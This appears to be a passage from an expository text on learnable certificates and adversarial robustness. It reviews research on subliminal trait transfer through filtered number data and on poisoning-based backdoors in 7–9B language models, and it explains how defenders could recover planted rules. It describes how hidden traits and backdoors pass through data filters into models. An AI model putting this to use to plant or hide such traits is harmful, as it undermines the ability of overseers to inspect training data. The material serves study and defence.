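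**Traits that pass through filtered data.** In 2025, Alex Cloud and colleagues reported that language models can pass on traits through data that seem unrelated to them. *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (Nief, Fu and colleagues, 2026) describes the procedure. Researchers instruct a teacher model to love cats, then have it continue lists of three-digit numbers. They remove every answer that contains anything except such numbers and separators, and train a student model on the rest. The student sometimes names the cat as its favourite animal, although it has never seen the instruction.

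The filter checks the format of the answers but not which digits the teacher tends to choose. Nief and colleagues found that the effect is fragile. It was strongest when they trained small add-on matrices of a certain size, a common shortcut called LoRA, and disappeared when they trained all the weights. In one test, a model mentioned wolves in 8.9 percent of its answers before training and in 50.4 percent afterwards. Removing the standard opening instruction used in training lowered the rate to 12.9 percent.

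This signal escaped a filter, but some efficient tests can detect it. Other researchers traced it to the digits that teacher and student would predict differently, and the effect vanished when training skipped those digits. The signal also lacks the main property of a certificate, because anyone can give a model the same instruction and produce more such lists. Still, the finding shows that people can inspect data closely, see only random-looking numbers, and miss a pattern that affects a model trained on that data.

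### Could a defender learn the check?

In Construction 7, the classifier's designer knows how to verify a signature. Nobody would supply a similar verification rule for photographs, so a defender would have to discover one. The defender could, for example, collect genuine photographs, make slightly altered copies, and train a program to tell them apart.

The number of examples need not be a problem. Suppose some program of at most 10,000 bits separates genuine from altered photographs perfectly. With about 700,000 labelled examples, any program within that limit that fits them all will, with 99 percent probability, also be right on at least 99 percent of new examples of the same kind. But finding such a program among some 2¹⁰⁰⁰⁰ candidates is computationally hard for the learner, which here would prevent the defender from exploiting the attacker's computational limits.

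Faster algorithms for such searches might not help the defender. If P equals NP, a defender could efficiently find a short, fast program that fits the examples, but attackers could forge certificates just as efficiently.

Being right on 99 percent of examples isn't enough, either. The defender makes the altered copies, while an attacker will look for changes that the learned program wrongly accepts. The program might detect the defender's alterations by some side effect of the editing without learning the real check, in which case attackers could evade it as they can other detectors.

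Kaneko (2026), in *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic*, proves a related limit for attackers who plant backdoors through training data. Such an attacker adds examples whose labels follow a secret rule, hoping that the trained model will follow it. If this works, the training procedure is an efficient way to learn the rule from labelled examples. A defender with as many labelled examples could run the same procedure and recover the rule. An attacker therefore can't use this method to plant a rule that no efficient algorithm can learn.

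Kaneko compared two kinds of secret rule in four language models with 7 to 9 billion parameters. When the rule depended on a single secret position in the input, the attacker's success and the defender's ability to reconstruct the rule rose together. When the rule used a full random key, which makes learning it about as hard as a standard lattice problem, attack and reconstruction both stayed at chance level.

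By the same reasoning, training on labelled photographs can teach a network to check a natural certificate only if the check is efficiently learnable. A certificate with a learnable check can still be useful, because forging it may remain hard. For example, some signature schemes verify a signature with quadratic equations. In a simplified version, each bit of the message records whether the sum of certain signature bits and products of two signature bits is odd or even. With a 100-bit signature, each equation has 5,051 possible terms. A defender who knows the general form can find out which terms occur by solving linear equations, using somewhat more than 5,051 genuine examples and no altered ones. A forger has to solve the quadratic equations for a signature that fits a chosen message, which cryptographers believe is infeasible for well-designed schemes.

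This works only because the defender knows the form of the equations and because the data contain no errors. With even modest noise, finding the terms becomes a version of learning parity with noise, which is probably infeasible at this size. A certificate in the pixels of photographs would have to be learnable despite camera noise.

A defender may not need to write down the checking rule. *A Cryptographic Perspective on Mitigation vs. Detection in Machine Learning* (Gluch and Goldwasser, 2025) studies defenders who know a family of possible tasks but learn about the actual one only from samples. If such a defender has a procedure that either classifies suspicious inputs correctly or flags them, they can test for tampering by comparing its answers with the original classifier's, because the two will often disagree on inputs that fool the classifier. For classification in this setting, the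 ability to correct errors is equivalent to the ability to detect them.

If no efficient learner can find the check in any form, a classifier that is robust only against efficient attackers would exist mathematically, but no one could train it, so the certificate would help nobody.

A person could still work out the rule by understanding how the data are produced, without learning it from labelled examples. That is how forensic examiners found the faint pattern of sensor noise in photographs.
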